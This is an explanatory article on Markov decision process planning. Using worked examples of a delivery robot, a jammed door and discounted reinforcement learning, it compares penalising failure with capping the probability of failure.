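# Penalties for failure versus limits on the probability of failure in Markov decision processes

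## What are the two ways of telling a planner how much failure matters?

A planner is a program that works out what a system should do, step by step, when the results of its actions are uncertain. Most planners look for the plan with the lowest average cost, where cost may be time, fuel, money or anything else that adds up. Some plans can also fail outright, as when a delivery robot tips over on a staircase and the parcel never arrives. Whoever sets up the planner then has to state how much such a failure matters, commonly in one of two ways. The first is to add a fixed penalty to the cost of every failed run and have the planner minimise the average total. The second is to limit the probability of failure to, say, one run in twenty, and have the planner find the plan with the lowest average cost within that limit.

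Penalizing failure and limiting its probability often lead to the same plan, but not always. The reasons lie in the mathematical model they share.

### Markov decision processes and policies

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a cost for each action, and a table of probabilities for which state comes next. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the system got there. For the delivery robot, a state might record its position and battery charge. The cost of driving down a corridor is the time it takes in seconds, and the robot usually reaches the far door but occasionally ends up with a wheel in a drain. If history matters, as with a door that jams after heavy use, the modeller has to include the relevant part of it in the state.

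A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, while a randomised policy may choose at random. The random choice can happen at every step, or the system can draw one deterministic policy at random before it starts and follow it to the end. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) calls the second arrangement a "mixture".

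Fix a policy π and a starting state, and the model becomes a lottery over runs. Each run has a total cost, and the average of those totals, weighted by how likely each run is, is the policy's expected cost:

expected cost of π = E[cost of step 0 + cost of step 1 + cost of step 2 + …]

The same lottery yields a second number, the success probability, which is the chance that a run reaches the goal. The failure probability is one minus the success probability. The first and second numbers cannot replace each other. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) gives a small example in which one action leads straight to the goal and another leads there through a chain of k intermediate states. Both succeed with certainty, so they have the same success probability, but if every step costs 1, the direct action costs 1 and the chain costs k + 1.

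A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. The robot on its side at the bottom of the stairs is in one. A policy can also fail without leading to a dead end, if it never has the robot attempt the task. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) therefore distinguishes a dead end from a dead end for a particular policy, which is a state from which that policy has no chance of reaching the goal, though another might. A robot whose policy is to stay in the depot starts in a dead end for that policy.

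### Why expected cost alone breaks down

The usual model for reaching a goal is the stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which the aim is to reach a goal state at the lowest expected cost. Costs stop accumulating once the system reaches that state. The problem is like finding the shortest route on a map, except that a turn may not lead where the driver meant to go. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) lists the two conditions in the standard definition. First, there must be at least one proper policy, meaning one that reaches the goal with probability one from every state. Second, every improper policy must have infinite expected cost from any state where it might fail to reach the goal.

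The second condition is useful because it makes policies that might never reach the goal infinitely costly. If every step has a positive cost, a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost, so minimising expected cost rules those policies out. Kolobov and colleagues show that this still works when the model contains dead ends, provided that some policy avoids all of them from the known starting state. That policy has finite expected cost, while policies that risk reaching a dead end have infinite expected cost.

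If no policy can avoid every dead end, a planner that minimizes expected cost can't rank the policies, because they all have infinite expected cost. Suppose the best available policy lands in a dead end 1% of the time and each step there costs 1. After a million steps there, the failed runs alone have added 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the average cost, and this amount keeps growing without limit. The same is true of a policy that fails 99% of the time, so its expected cost is also infinite.

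This is an ordinary situation. Roche and colleagues consider firefighting drones in turbulent air, where any flight plan carries some risk of a crash. Chang and Bansal reduce the situation to a single decision between two actions. One reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 3/4, and both otherwise end in a sink. No proper policy exists, so this is not a stochastic shortest path problem. The success probability is still well defined, and its maximum is 3/4.

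The breakdown also shows up in the algorithms. Value iteration, the basic method for solving these problems, keeps an estimate J(s) of the cost of finishing from each state s and repeatedly replaces it using the Bellman equation:

J(s) = minimum over actions a of [cost of a in s + average of J(next state)]

In an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, the cost estimates converge. But at a dead end where every step has a cost, each sweep adds the cost of another step, so the estimate grows without bound.

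If costs stop accumulating once a run has failed, the totals are finite, but failure itself adds no cost. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example where waiting in the dead end costs nothing. One policy reaches the goal 95% of the time at an expected cost of 1.1. Another reaches it 5% of the time at an expected cost of −0.9, because its first action has a negative cost (a small reward). Minimising expected cost selects the second. If waiting in the dead end costs 1 per step instead, every policy has infinite expected cost. Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs, also keeps the totals finite, but Teichteil-Königsbuch objects that the costs of failed runs can still lead the planner to choose policies that do not maximise the chance of success.

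The problem arises even without negative costs. If costs stop accumulating at failure, a delivery robot minimizes its total cost by not delivering. The instruction therefore has to account for failure separately from the running costs.

### A price or a cap

Write C(π) for the expected cost of policy π up to the moment a run ends, whether it ends at the goal or in failure, and F(π) for the policy's failure probability. The first instruction is the weighted objective:

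minimise C(π) + D × F(π)

Here D is the penalty weight, which the designer sets by hand in the same units as the costs. If costs are in cents, D = 50 means that losing a parcel counts as much as 50 cents of driving.

Kolobov and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but at enormous expense. A scheduled flight with a layover is far cheaper but may miss the connection. Since missing the concert costs no more than the ticket price, which is D, they conclude that a rational traveller takes the scheduled flight.

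Their formal version also lets the system give up. Wherever the expected cost of continuing would be D or more, the system stops and incurs a cost of D instead, so no state can have an expected cost above D. Without this option, a state from which the goal is still reachable could be worse than a dead end. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1), for some small positive ε, and leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε. Raising D does not help, because the excess is always ε.

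The second instruction is the probability constraint:

minimise C(π) subject to F(π) ≤ δ

The limit δ is a probability, so it has no units. Otsubo poses the problem in this form, searching among all policies whose failure probability stays below a chosen threshold. Roche and colleagues let a human operator set a minimum success probability, which is equivalent, since at least 95% success means at most 5% failure. In formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems against exact requirements, a threshold often stands alone. For example, *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines a requirement that the chance of reaching a target exceed a given number. Many policies may meet such a requirement, so the cost term is still needed to choose among them.

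A problem with a probability constraint is a special case of a constrained MDP, in which one expected quantity is optimised while others have to stay within stated limits. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a robot that must maintain a success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. Failure fits this form if the model records a second quantity that is 1 when a run fails and 0 otherwise, since the average of that quantity is the failure probability. The penalty and the limit therefore use the same two averages, C and F. The penalty trades one against the other at a fixed rate. Under the limit, F only determines which policies are allowed, and the planner then looks for the one with the lowest C.

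The limit on the probability of failure comes from operations research. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) describes how Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes led Kallenberg to work on linear programming methods for MDPs. Derman and Veinott's 1972 note *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear side conditions. The penalty for dead ends comes from probabilistic planning in artificial intelligence. In 2005, Bonet and Geffner's mGPT planner let users set the penalty, D, and in 2012 Kolobov and colleagues developed a theory of it.

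Some planners follow a priority (or lexicographic) rule instead of setting a penalty for failure or a limit on its probability. The rule first makes success as likely as possible and uses cost only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues adopt such a rule for an ascent of Mount Everest, where they treat the penalty as infinite because a dead end means death. Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed one in the same year.

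Researchers also differ over which runs count towards the cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch averages only over the runs that reach the goal, and so do Roche and colleagues, who argue that ten seconds of flight before a crash contribute nothing to putting out a fire. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, keep the priority rule but include the cost of failed runs. C(π), as defined above, also covers all runs.

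### A delivery robot with four options

Suppose the robot has one parcel to deliver and three routes to choose from. Route A is short and crosses a busy loading yard. Route B avoids the yard but uses a steep ramp. Route C goes the long way round on level ground. The robot can also stay in the depot, which has zero cost but never delivers the parcel.

| Option | Failure probability | Expected cost |
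|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10% | 10 |
| Route B | 5% | 18 |
| Route C | 1% | 20 |
| Not setting out | 100% | 0 |

This MDP has one decision, at the depot, and each route leads either to the customer's door or to a dead end. No option is certain to succeed, so the robot has no proper policy. A run ends on delivery or failure, and staying in the depot counts as an immediate failure. Without that convention, waiting in the depot at some cost per minute would be another way to accumulate infinite cost.

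The costs are averages over all runs, including failed ones. Route A's 10 might come from successful trips that cost 10.5 on average and failed trips that end early at an average cost of 5.5, since 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 10. Averaging only the successful trips would give 10.5 instead. None of the figures in the table includes a penalty.

We can plot the options as points, with failure probability on the horizontal axis and expected cost on the vertical axis. Route C is at (0.01, 20), Route B is at (0.05, 18), Route A is at (0.10, 10), and not setting out is at (1, 0). A point below and to the left of another is better on both measures. No option here is better than another on both, because in every pair the one with the lower expected cost fails more often.

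The added probability of failure per unit of cost saved varies widely. Going from C to B saves 2 units of cost and adds four percentage points of failure. Going from B to A saves 8 units and adds five points. Going from A to staying at home saves 10 units and adds ninety points.

Randomised policies can achieve combinations of expected cost and failure probability between those of the individual routes. If the robot tosses a fair coin in the depot and takes A on heads and C on tails, its expected cost is 15 and its failure probability is 5.5%, exactly halfway between the two routes. A biased coin gives any other point on the straight line from A to C. At a failure probability of 5%, the expected cost on that line is about 15.6, compared with 18 for route B.

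## What does a penalty for failure make a system do?

With a penalty weight D, the total for each of the delivery robot's options is its expected cost plus D times its probability of failure. The total is 10 + 0.1D for route A, 18 + 0.05D for route B and 20 + 0.01D for route C. Staying in the depot has zero expected cost but always fails, so its total is D. The planner picks the option with the lowest total, so its choice depends on D.

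| Option | D = 5 | D = 50 | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10.5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Route B | 18.25 | 20.5 | 23 | 28 |
| Route C | 20.05 | 20.5 | 21 | 22 |
| Not setting out | 5 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

The robot stays at home when D is below about 11.1, takes route A when D is between 11.1 and about 111.1, and takes route C when D is higher. Staying at home and route A have equal totals when D = 10 + 0.1D, so D = 10/0.9, or about 11.1. Routes A and C have equal totals when 10 + 0.1D = 20 + 0.01D, so D = 10/0.09, or about 111.1. Route B doesn't have the lowest total at any D.

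### An exchange rate between cost and failure

Each switching point is the extra cost of a safer option divided by the failure probability it removes. If policy π′ is safer than π but costs more, the planner prefers π′ exactly when

[C(π′) − C(π)] / [F(π) − F(π′)] < D

D therefore sets the rate at which the planner trades cost against the probability of failure. At D = 100, it accepts up to 1 unit of extra cost for each percentage point reduction in that probability. Moving from route A to route C reduces the probability by nine points and adds 10 units of cost, or about 1.11 units per point. The planner rejects this move at D = 100 but accepts it at D = 120, where the limit is 1.2 units per point.

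The penalty D does not directly set the failure rate. The robot loses 10% of its parcels at D = 111 and 1% at D = 112. Someone who wants to lose at most 5% has to work out which values of D achieve this, and the answer depends on which routes are available.

A system may choose the riskier option even when the penalty for failure seems severe. Suppose a factory can run a machine at an expected cost of 500 with a 5% chance of failure, or at an expected cost of 100 with a 10% chance. The safer policy costs 400 more and lowers the failure probability by 0.05, so the two break even at a penalty of D = 400/0.05 = 8,000. With a penalty of 5,000, ten times the safer policy's running cost, the system still chooses the riskier policy because its total expected cost is 600, compared with 750 for the safer one.

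At the break-even point, the weighted objective gives both policies the same value. Kolobov and colleagues show this with three states: a start, a goal and a dead end. One action costs 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability. The other costs 3 and always leads to the goal. With a penalty of D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one. Both are optimal, so a planner may return a policy that fails half the time or one that never fails, depending on an incidental detail such as the order in which the program lists the actions. Kolobov and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which accounts for the success probability only through its effect on expected cost.

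### The option to give up

Kolobov and colleagues build the option to give up into the Bellman equation by adding one more term to the minimum:

J(s) = min { D, minimum over actions a of [cost of a in s + average of J(next state)] }

Capping each state's estimated cost at the penalty D fixes value iteration, whose estimates otherwise grow forever at a dead end. Suppose every step in a dead end costs 1 and D is 100. The estimate for that state starts at zero, rises by 1 with each sweep, and stops at 100. The planner doesn't need a list of dead ends beforehand, which is useful because finding them is often part of the planning problem.

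The same cap prevents live states from being rated worse than dead ones, which can happen when the system has to make an attempt that costs more than it is worth. With D = 100, a 1% chance of avoiding the penalty is worth 1, so a system that can give up won't take an action that costs 1.01 and offers only that chance.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. They add an action to every state that costs D and leads straight to the goal. The goal can then be reached with certainty from every state, so a proper policy exists and the standard algorithms work. Conversely, any ordinary problem becomes a finite-penalty problem if D is high enough that giving up is never the better choice. They point out that this second conversion is impractical because choosing such a D requires already knowing the optimal costs.

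In the converted model, giving up counts as reaching the goal, so every policy that eventually gives up or succeeds appears to reach it with certainty. To find out how often the parcel arrives, one has to calculate the success probability in the original model. The rule also compares D only with the cost still to come, not with the cost already incurred. If D is 30 and a closed bridge leaves the robot with a detour costing 35, the robot gives up, even if it is already most of the way to the customer.

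Some models mark the failure state from the start, so a designer can attach the penalty to it directly. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) does this for a navigating robot, with a terminal cost of zero at the goal and a fixed positive cost at a crash state. This is simpler, but the effect of a small penalty depends on whether the system can also give up elsewhere.

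### When early failures are cheap

Roche and colleagues construct a case in which a penalty selects a policy that looks worse in every respect that matters to the operator. A safe policy always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky policy reaches it only 40% of the time, and its successful runs cost 25. The other 60% of its runs end in a dead end after a single step costing 5. With D = 10, the risky policy's total is

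0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

which beats the certain 20. Most of the risky runs end before they have cost much, and this pulls the average down. Roche and colleagues call the result a failure-seeking bias.

The example depends on charging the penalty only at the dead end. If the planner could give up from the start, it would stop immediately at a cost of 10, which is lower than both 19 and 20. The risky policy would not be the best choice at any D, because the planner would give up at once below D = 20 and take the safe route above it.

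This holds whenever the alternative is certain to succeed. Suppose a risky policy has a lower total cost than the safe policy, even though its successful runs have at least as high a cost as the safe policy's. Then the average cost of its failed runs, including the penalty, must be lower than the cost of succeeding. D must therefore also be lower than the cost of succeeding, and giving up immediately has an even lower total cost than the risky policy. In the counterexample, the penalty is too low to make the trip worthwhile.

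The bias can persist despite the option to give up if both policies sometimes fail. Suppose the penalty D is 100 and one policy succeeds 90% of the time, at an average cost of 20 when it succeeds and 60 when it fails. Its total is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 160 = 34. Another policy succeeds 88% of the time, at an average cost of 21 when it succeeds and only 1 when it fails. Its total is 0.88 × 21 + 0.12 × 101 = 30.6, so minimizing the total selects it even though it fails more often and has a higher average cost when it succeeds. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the cost measures. An operator may sensibly want to save fuel on failed deliveries, but for the firefighting drones of Roche and colleagues, the length of a failed flight is irrelevant.

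In a larger problem, with 1,302 states, a large enough penalty determined how safe the policy was, even though the planner also had to meet a minimum success probability. A vehicle crosses a triangular grid and may get a flat tyre after each move. The longer route along the edge has spare tyres, while most of the interior has none. The planner minimised cost plus penalty, subject to the required minimum. With a penalty of 100, the vehicle always reached the goal, whatever the minimum. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded about 94% of the time even when the minimum was 15%. The minimum affected the success rate only at penalties of 5 and 20.

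### How discounting changes the penalty

Many planners and most reinforcement learning systems (programs that learn a policy by trial and error) also use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. They multiply each cost that arises t steps from now by γ^t, including the penalty for failure. With γ = 0.99 and D = 1,000, a failure at step 10 adds 904 to the total, one at step 100 adds 366, and one at step 500 adds less than 7.

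The penalty term then changes from D × F(π) to D times the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which a run fails and successful runs count as zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) notes that a running sum of failure signals gives a probability when the discount factor is 1. Discounting distorts success in the same way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a system without randomness, safe arrival after N steps has a discounted value of γ^N, which approaches 1 only as γ does.

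A discount factor is justified if it describes something real. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) mentions the standard interpretation of γ as the probability of "staying alive" at each step. If γ = 0.99, every run has a 1% chance per step of ending for some outside reason. A failure due at step 100 then has a 63% chance of never happening, so it makes sense to count it for less. If the robot faces no such interruptions, discounting understates the damage, and between two policies that fail equally often it favours the one that fails later.

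This matters most when failure becomes unavoidable long before it happens. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) analyse a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end. If it falls off the ledge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling and receives the penalty only when it hits the ground. Suppose the robot starts at the ledge and needs five units of time to reach the far end. Without discounting, if the fall lasts one unit, a penalty above 6 is enough to keep the robot on the shelf, because crossing loses 5 points and falling gains 1. If the fall lasts five units, the penalty has to exceed 10.

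Massiani and colleagues multiply a reward at time t by e^(−t/τ), so a small τ gives later rewards little weight. With τ = 1, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for the short fall and 295 for the long one. The first figure is below 6 because discounting also reduces the reward the robot loses by walking to the far end. The second is large because the required penalty grows exponentially with the length of the fall. If one doomed state leads to another, they recommend penalising the first. Here that would mean penalising the robot when it leaves the ledge rather than when it hits the ground.

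Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar condition for systems without randomness. One of their illustrations is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time. If an unsafe event always follows within H steps of such a point, and the system incurs the penalty at every step from then on, the penalty per step is sufficient if it exceeds

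(r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards available in one step. In experiments with simulated legged robots, Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, so dividing by γ^H increased the first term by only 11%. With H = 500, it would multiply that term by about 152. Discounting does little harm to a penalty for falling over, but a penalty for a slow failure can almost disappear.

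Discounting can create a finite penalty that nobody chose. A dead end that costs 1 per step has infinite total cost without discounting, but its discounted cost is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, show that this can stop a robot from reaching a goal even when nothing is random and no state is a dead end. Their robot starts at position 0 on a line, with the goal at position 5. An action at position n costs n + 1, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 without discounting. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is about 11.4 for the trip and 10 for pushing against the wall, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

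A higher discount factor makes this less likely but doesn't always prevent it. Teichteil-Königsbuch tested discounted planners on two standard benchmarks in which every dead end had the same cost. The planners found the policies with the highest success probability once γ was above 0.95 on one benchmark and above 0.3 on the other, though he notes that nobody can know the necessary value in advance. He then designed a grid whose doors could close permanently and trap the agent. Once closed, the doors on the safest route added 3 to the cost of every later move, while those on a riskier route added only 1. Two discounted planners failed to find the safest policy even with γ above 0.99. Raising γ increases the total cost of being trapped on either route, but that cost remains higher on the safer one.

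### When failure has a real price

The case for a penalty is strongest when failure has a known price in the same units as the running costs. In the concert trip of Kolobov and colleagues, suppose for illustration that the ticket cost 300 and is wasted if the traveller misses the concert. A business jet costs 5,000 and has a 1% chance of arriving late, while a scheduled flight costs 200 and has a 30% chance of missing the connection. Including the expected loss of the ticket, the jet costs 5,003, the scheduled flight 290 and staying at home 300, so the traveller takes the scheduled flight. If the ticket had cost 250, the flight's total would be 275 and staying at home would be cheaper. A traveller who insisted on a 95% chance of arriving would have to hire the jet, spending 4,800 more than on the scheduled flight to reduce the risk of losing a 300 ticket.

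When a system repeats the same task many times, the weighted total is close to what its operator actually pays. Suppose each lost parcel costs the delivery company 80 in compensation. Over 1,000 deliveries, route A loses about 100 parcels and costs 18,000 in all, while route C loses about 10 and costs 20,800. If compensation covers the loss, the company has no financial reason to choose C, even though A fails ten times as often.

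The penalty has to match the failure, but a single D often covers several kinds of failure. In the robot example, the same D applies to staying in the depot and to overturning on the ramp. Suppose that leaving a parcel in the depot costs the company 15, because it goes out the next day, while an accident costs 200, because it destroys the parcel and damages the robot. Staying in the depot then costs 15, while route C, the cheapest of the three routes, has a total of 20 + 0.01 × 200 = 22, so the robot should wait. With D = 200 for every failure, the planner sends the robot out on route C because staying in the depot would also incur a penalty of 200. Separate penalties for the two outcomes correct this, provided that the company knows what each outcome costs.

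## What does a limit on failure make a system do?

With a limit of 5% on the probability of failure, the delivery robot can't take route A every time, because A fails on 10% of trips. Routes B and C both stay within the limit. B has the lower cost, 18, so it is the best single route, although no penalty weight would have made the robot choose it.

A robot that can choose at random does better. If it takes A with probability 4/9 and C with probability 5/9, its failure probability is 4/9 × 10% + 5/9 × 1% = 5%, and its expected cost is 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 20 = 15.56. There are separate objections to choosing at random, but no policy that meets the limit has a lower expected cost.

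| Limit on failure | Best single option | Cost | Best random draw | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | – | none | – |
| 1% | C | 20 | C every time | 20 |
| 5% | B | 18 | A 4/9, C 5/9 | 15.56 |
| 10% | A | 10 | A every time | 10 |
| 20% | A | 10 | A 8/9, depot 1/9 | 8.89 |

A limit of 0.5% has no solution, since even route C fails 1% of the time. A penalty always yields some plan, but if every plan's probability of failure exceeds the limit, the planner has to report that it found none.

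The opposite happens when the limit is 20%. Route A fails 10% of the time, half as often as the limit permits, so the robot stays in the depot on one trip in nine, on average, to save the cost of driving. Its failure probability is then 8/9 × 10% + 1/9 × 100% = 20%. The robot gains nothing by succeeding more often than the limit requires, so it uses the permitted failures where they save the most.

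### Finding the best policy with a linear programme

Comparing policies one by one works for four options but not for a real planning problem. With 100 states and three actions in each, there are 3^100 deterministic policies, a number with 48 digits. The standard method treats the problem as a constrained MDP that limits the failure probability to at most δ.

A linear programme can solve this problem. It minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software can handle very large linear programmes. Each variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s before the run ends. Together, these variables form the policy's occupancy measure. If c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, the policy's expected cost is the sum of c(s, a) × x(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in x.

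Not every set of numbers x describes a possible policy. The system can only leave a state as often as it enters it, so for every state s in which a run can continue,

sum over a of x(s, a) = start(s) + sum over s′ and a′ of P(s | s′, a′) × x(s′, a′)

Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. These equations work like those for water in a network of pipes. One unit flows in at the start, divides at each state, and drains away at the goal or at a failure. The amount that reaches the goal is the success probability, so the limit on failure becomes one more linear condition:

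sum over s and a of P(goal | s, a) × x(s, a) ≥ 1 − δ

Trevizan and colleagues use a programme of this kind for their priority rule. They first find the highest success probability any policy can achieve, then minimise cost while holding the flow into the goal at that value. Replacing that maximum with a chosen probability gives the programme above.

The delivery robot's only decision is at the depot, so the four variables are the probabilities of the four options. They must add up to 1, and the flow into the goal is 0.90x(A) + 0.95x(B) + 0.99x(C). With a 5% limit on failure, the solution is x(A) = 4/9 and x(C) = 5/9.

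An example from Roche and colleagues has a loop, which makes the flow equations do more work. It can be pictured as a robot at a jammed door. A careful attempt costs 5 and opens the door 10% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing. Forcing the door costs 1 and opens it 60% of the time, but otherwise breaks it for good. If x₁ and x₂ are the expected numbers of careful and forceful attempts, flow conservation gives

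x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.9x₁

because nine careful attempts in ten leave the robot where it was. Being careful every time takes ten attempts on average and costs 50, with certain success. Forcing the door at once costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the operator requires 80%. The success condition is 0.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≥ 0.8, and the cheapest solution is x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0.5, at a cost of 25.5.

Dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state turns the solution into a policy. At every attempt on the door, the robot is careful with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, and otherwise forces the door.

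With a single limit, the system needs to choose at random in at most one state, and only between two actions, however large the problem is. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. Here there is one constraint for each state and one for the limit. Each state that the system visits needs at least one non-zero variable, which leaves at most one for a second action in one of those states.

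### Which costs count when a run fails

A limit caps the probability of failure, but the planner still needs a rule for counting the cost of a failed run. One convention is to count all costs, including those that arise after the failure. Those costs may never end, so planners that count them either stop after a fixed number of steps or add a fixed cost for leaving a dead end. This fixed cost is a penalty used alongside the limit, and a large one can make the limit irrelevant, as it did for the vehicle with flat tyres.

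The second convention is to count costs only up to the dead end, as C(π) does. Runs that fail early then add little to the expected cost, which biases the planner towards risky policies. A limit on the probability of failure restricts this bias but doesn't remove it. In the counterexample of Roche and colleagues, the risky policy succeeds only 40% of the time, but without a penalty its expected cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13, compared with 20 for the safe policy. If the operator requires 70% success, a planner that has only these two policies uses each half the time, for an expected cost of 16.5. The average cost of a successful run is then 21.4, so the operator gets more failures and slower successes than with the safe policy alone.

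The third convention leaves failed runs out of the average. Successful trips on route A have an average cost of 10.5, whether or not the robot sometimes stays in the depot. Under a generous limit of 20%, the delivery robot therefore no longer has any reason to leave parcels undelivered.

Otsubo compared the second and third conventions in a simulation. A robot crosses a square room with two obstacles, adjusting its heading every tenth of a second with a random error of up to 15 degrees. Hitting an obstacle or a wall is a failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 5%. Under policies that made failure as unlikely as possible, the robot mostly took a long detour. It collided 9 and 12 times in 100,000 runs under the two conventions, and the cost of a successful run was about 19.3. When the policy only had to stay within the 5% limit, the robot took the shorter route more often. It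 collided 3,014 times under each convention, and the cost of a successful run fell by about 17%, to 16.1.

Otsubo then raised the cost of hitting a wall from 1 to 100 per step. When the cost of failed runs was counted, wall collisions fell from 250 to zero, while collisions with obstacles rose from 2,764 to 3,083. When it was ignored, wall collisions hardly changed, going from 279 to 264. A limit alone treats all failures alike, so to make the robot prefer the milder kind, the designer has to count the cost of failed runs or set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

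The robot failed on about 3% of runs although the limit was 5%, probably in part because of how Otsubo approximates the probability of failure. He adds 1 − γ for each step before the robot reaches the goal, discounting each later step by a further factor of γ. A run that never reaches the goal totals exactly 1, but a run that reaches it after N steps still totals 1 − γ^N rather than 0. With his value of γ = 0.999, a successful run of 16 steps counts as 1.6% of a failure. The approximation always overestimates the probability of failure, so the policy it yields stays within the true limit but leaves some of the allowance unused.

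### Minimising the cost of successful runs

Roche and colleagues combine the third convention with a minimum success probability. Their planner minimises

expected cost of successful runs = E[cost × success] / success probability

where "success" is 1 for a run that reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. If the operator sets the minimum to the highest achievable probability, the result is Teichteil-Königsbuch's priority rule. In a problem without dead ends, a minimum of 100% gives the ordinary stochastic shortest path problem.

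The linear programme above can't solve this problem, partly because of the ratio, but also because money or time already spent enters the average only if the run succeeds. If two runs are in the same state after spending 5 and 35, a success adds a very different amount to the average in each case. The best action can therefore depend on the cost so far, which the occupancy measure does not record.

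The robot at the jammed door can meet the 80% requirement in at least three ways. It can toss a fair coin at the start to decide whether to be careful throughout or force the door at once. It can be careful with probability 10/11 at every attempt, as in the linear programme's solution. Or it can make six or seven careful attempts, with the number drawn at the start, and then force the door. All three have the same expected cost over all runs, 25.5, but the cost of their successful runs differs. It is 31.6 for the coin toss, 26 for the constant probability and about 23.4, the lowest possible, for the six or seven careful attempts.

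The third policy does well partly because it takes risks only on runs that have already accumulated a cost of 30 or 35. If such a run fails, its high cost is left out of the average. Excluding failed runs therefore removes the incentive to fail early but creates an incentive to fail late, which only the minimum success probability limits. Excluding them is harmless for a drone whose flight time matters only if it reaches the fire, but it gives a poor measure if the operator pays for fuel on every flight.

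To compute such policies, Roche and colleagues add the cost so far to the state. This requires whole-number costs and a fixed budget, and a run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure. The solver starts with a guess λ for the lowest achievable average cost and minimises E[cost × success] − λ × success probability within the limit. It then replaces λ with the average cost of the policy it finds, and repeats until λ stops changing. The result is a random choice, made once before the run, between at most two deterministic policies. Tracking cost in the state makes the model much larger, and one grid grows from 1,302 states to about 103,000.

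Roche and colleagues tested the method on 16 problems. Nine were versions of the grid with flat tyres, and in the other seven an agent had to cross a river by a safe bridge or through a current that might sweep it over a waterfall. The table shows how much each method reduced the cost of successful runs compared with the priority rule. The constrained MDP was the usual kind, with a penalty at dead ends, and at each threshold they used whichever of four penalties worked best.

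| Problems | Constrained MDP, average saving | Roche and colleagues, average saving | Roche and colleagues, largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tyres (9) | 0–7% | 10–23% | 28–60% |
| River (7) | 0–40% | 23–50% | 45–61% |

The new method's solver took less than 5 seconds on every problem, and the constrained MDP took up to 51. On the grid examined most closely, its success probability stayed close to the set minimum. Even when both methods had a 2% success probability, successful runs had a cost of 28.4 with the new method and 39.8 with the constrained MDP.

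The comparison favours the new method because neither competitor tries to minimise the cost of successful runs. Roche and colleagues acknowledge this but say that no earlier planner tries to do so. The averages cover 20 evenly spaced thresholds for the probability of success, including low ones that few operators would choose. The savings shrink as the required probability approaches its maximum.

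### Limits on averages, on probabilities and on every run

"Keep the system safe" can mean any of several limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes seven, which differ mainly in whether they apply to an average, to the probability of an event, or to every run.

A limit on an average can permit serious failures. Suppose a robot's battery holds 100 units of energy, and a policy uses 60 units on 90% of runs but needs 400 on the other 10%. The policy's expected use is 94 units, so it meets a limit of 100 on expected use, but it leaves the robot stranded on 10% of runs. A limit below 10% on the probability of running out would rule out this policy, as would a limit of 100 units on every run.

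A limit that every run must meet is the strictest kind, and it is convenient to enforce if the system can track its remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping a running total within a limit is equivalent to keeping the cost of each step within the remaining budget. The robot then only has to check whether its next move uses more charge than it has left. Such a strict limit lowers performance. If a problem has unavoidable dead ends, no policy can guarantee that every run will succeed.

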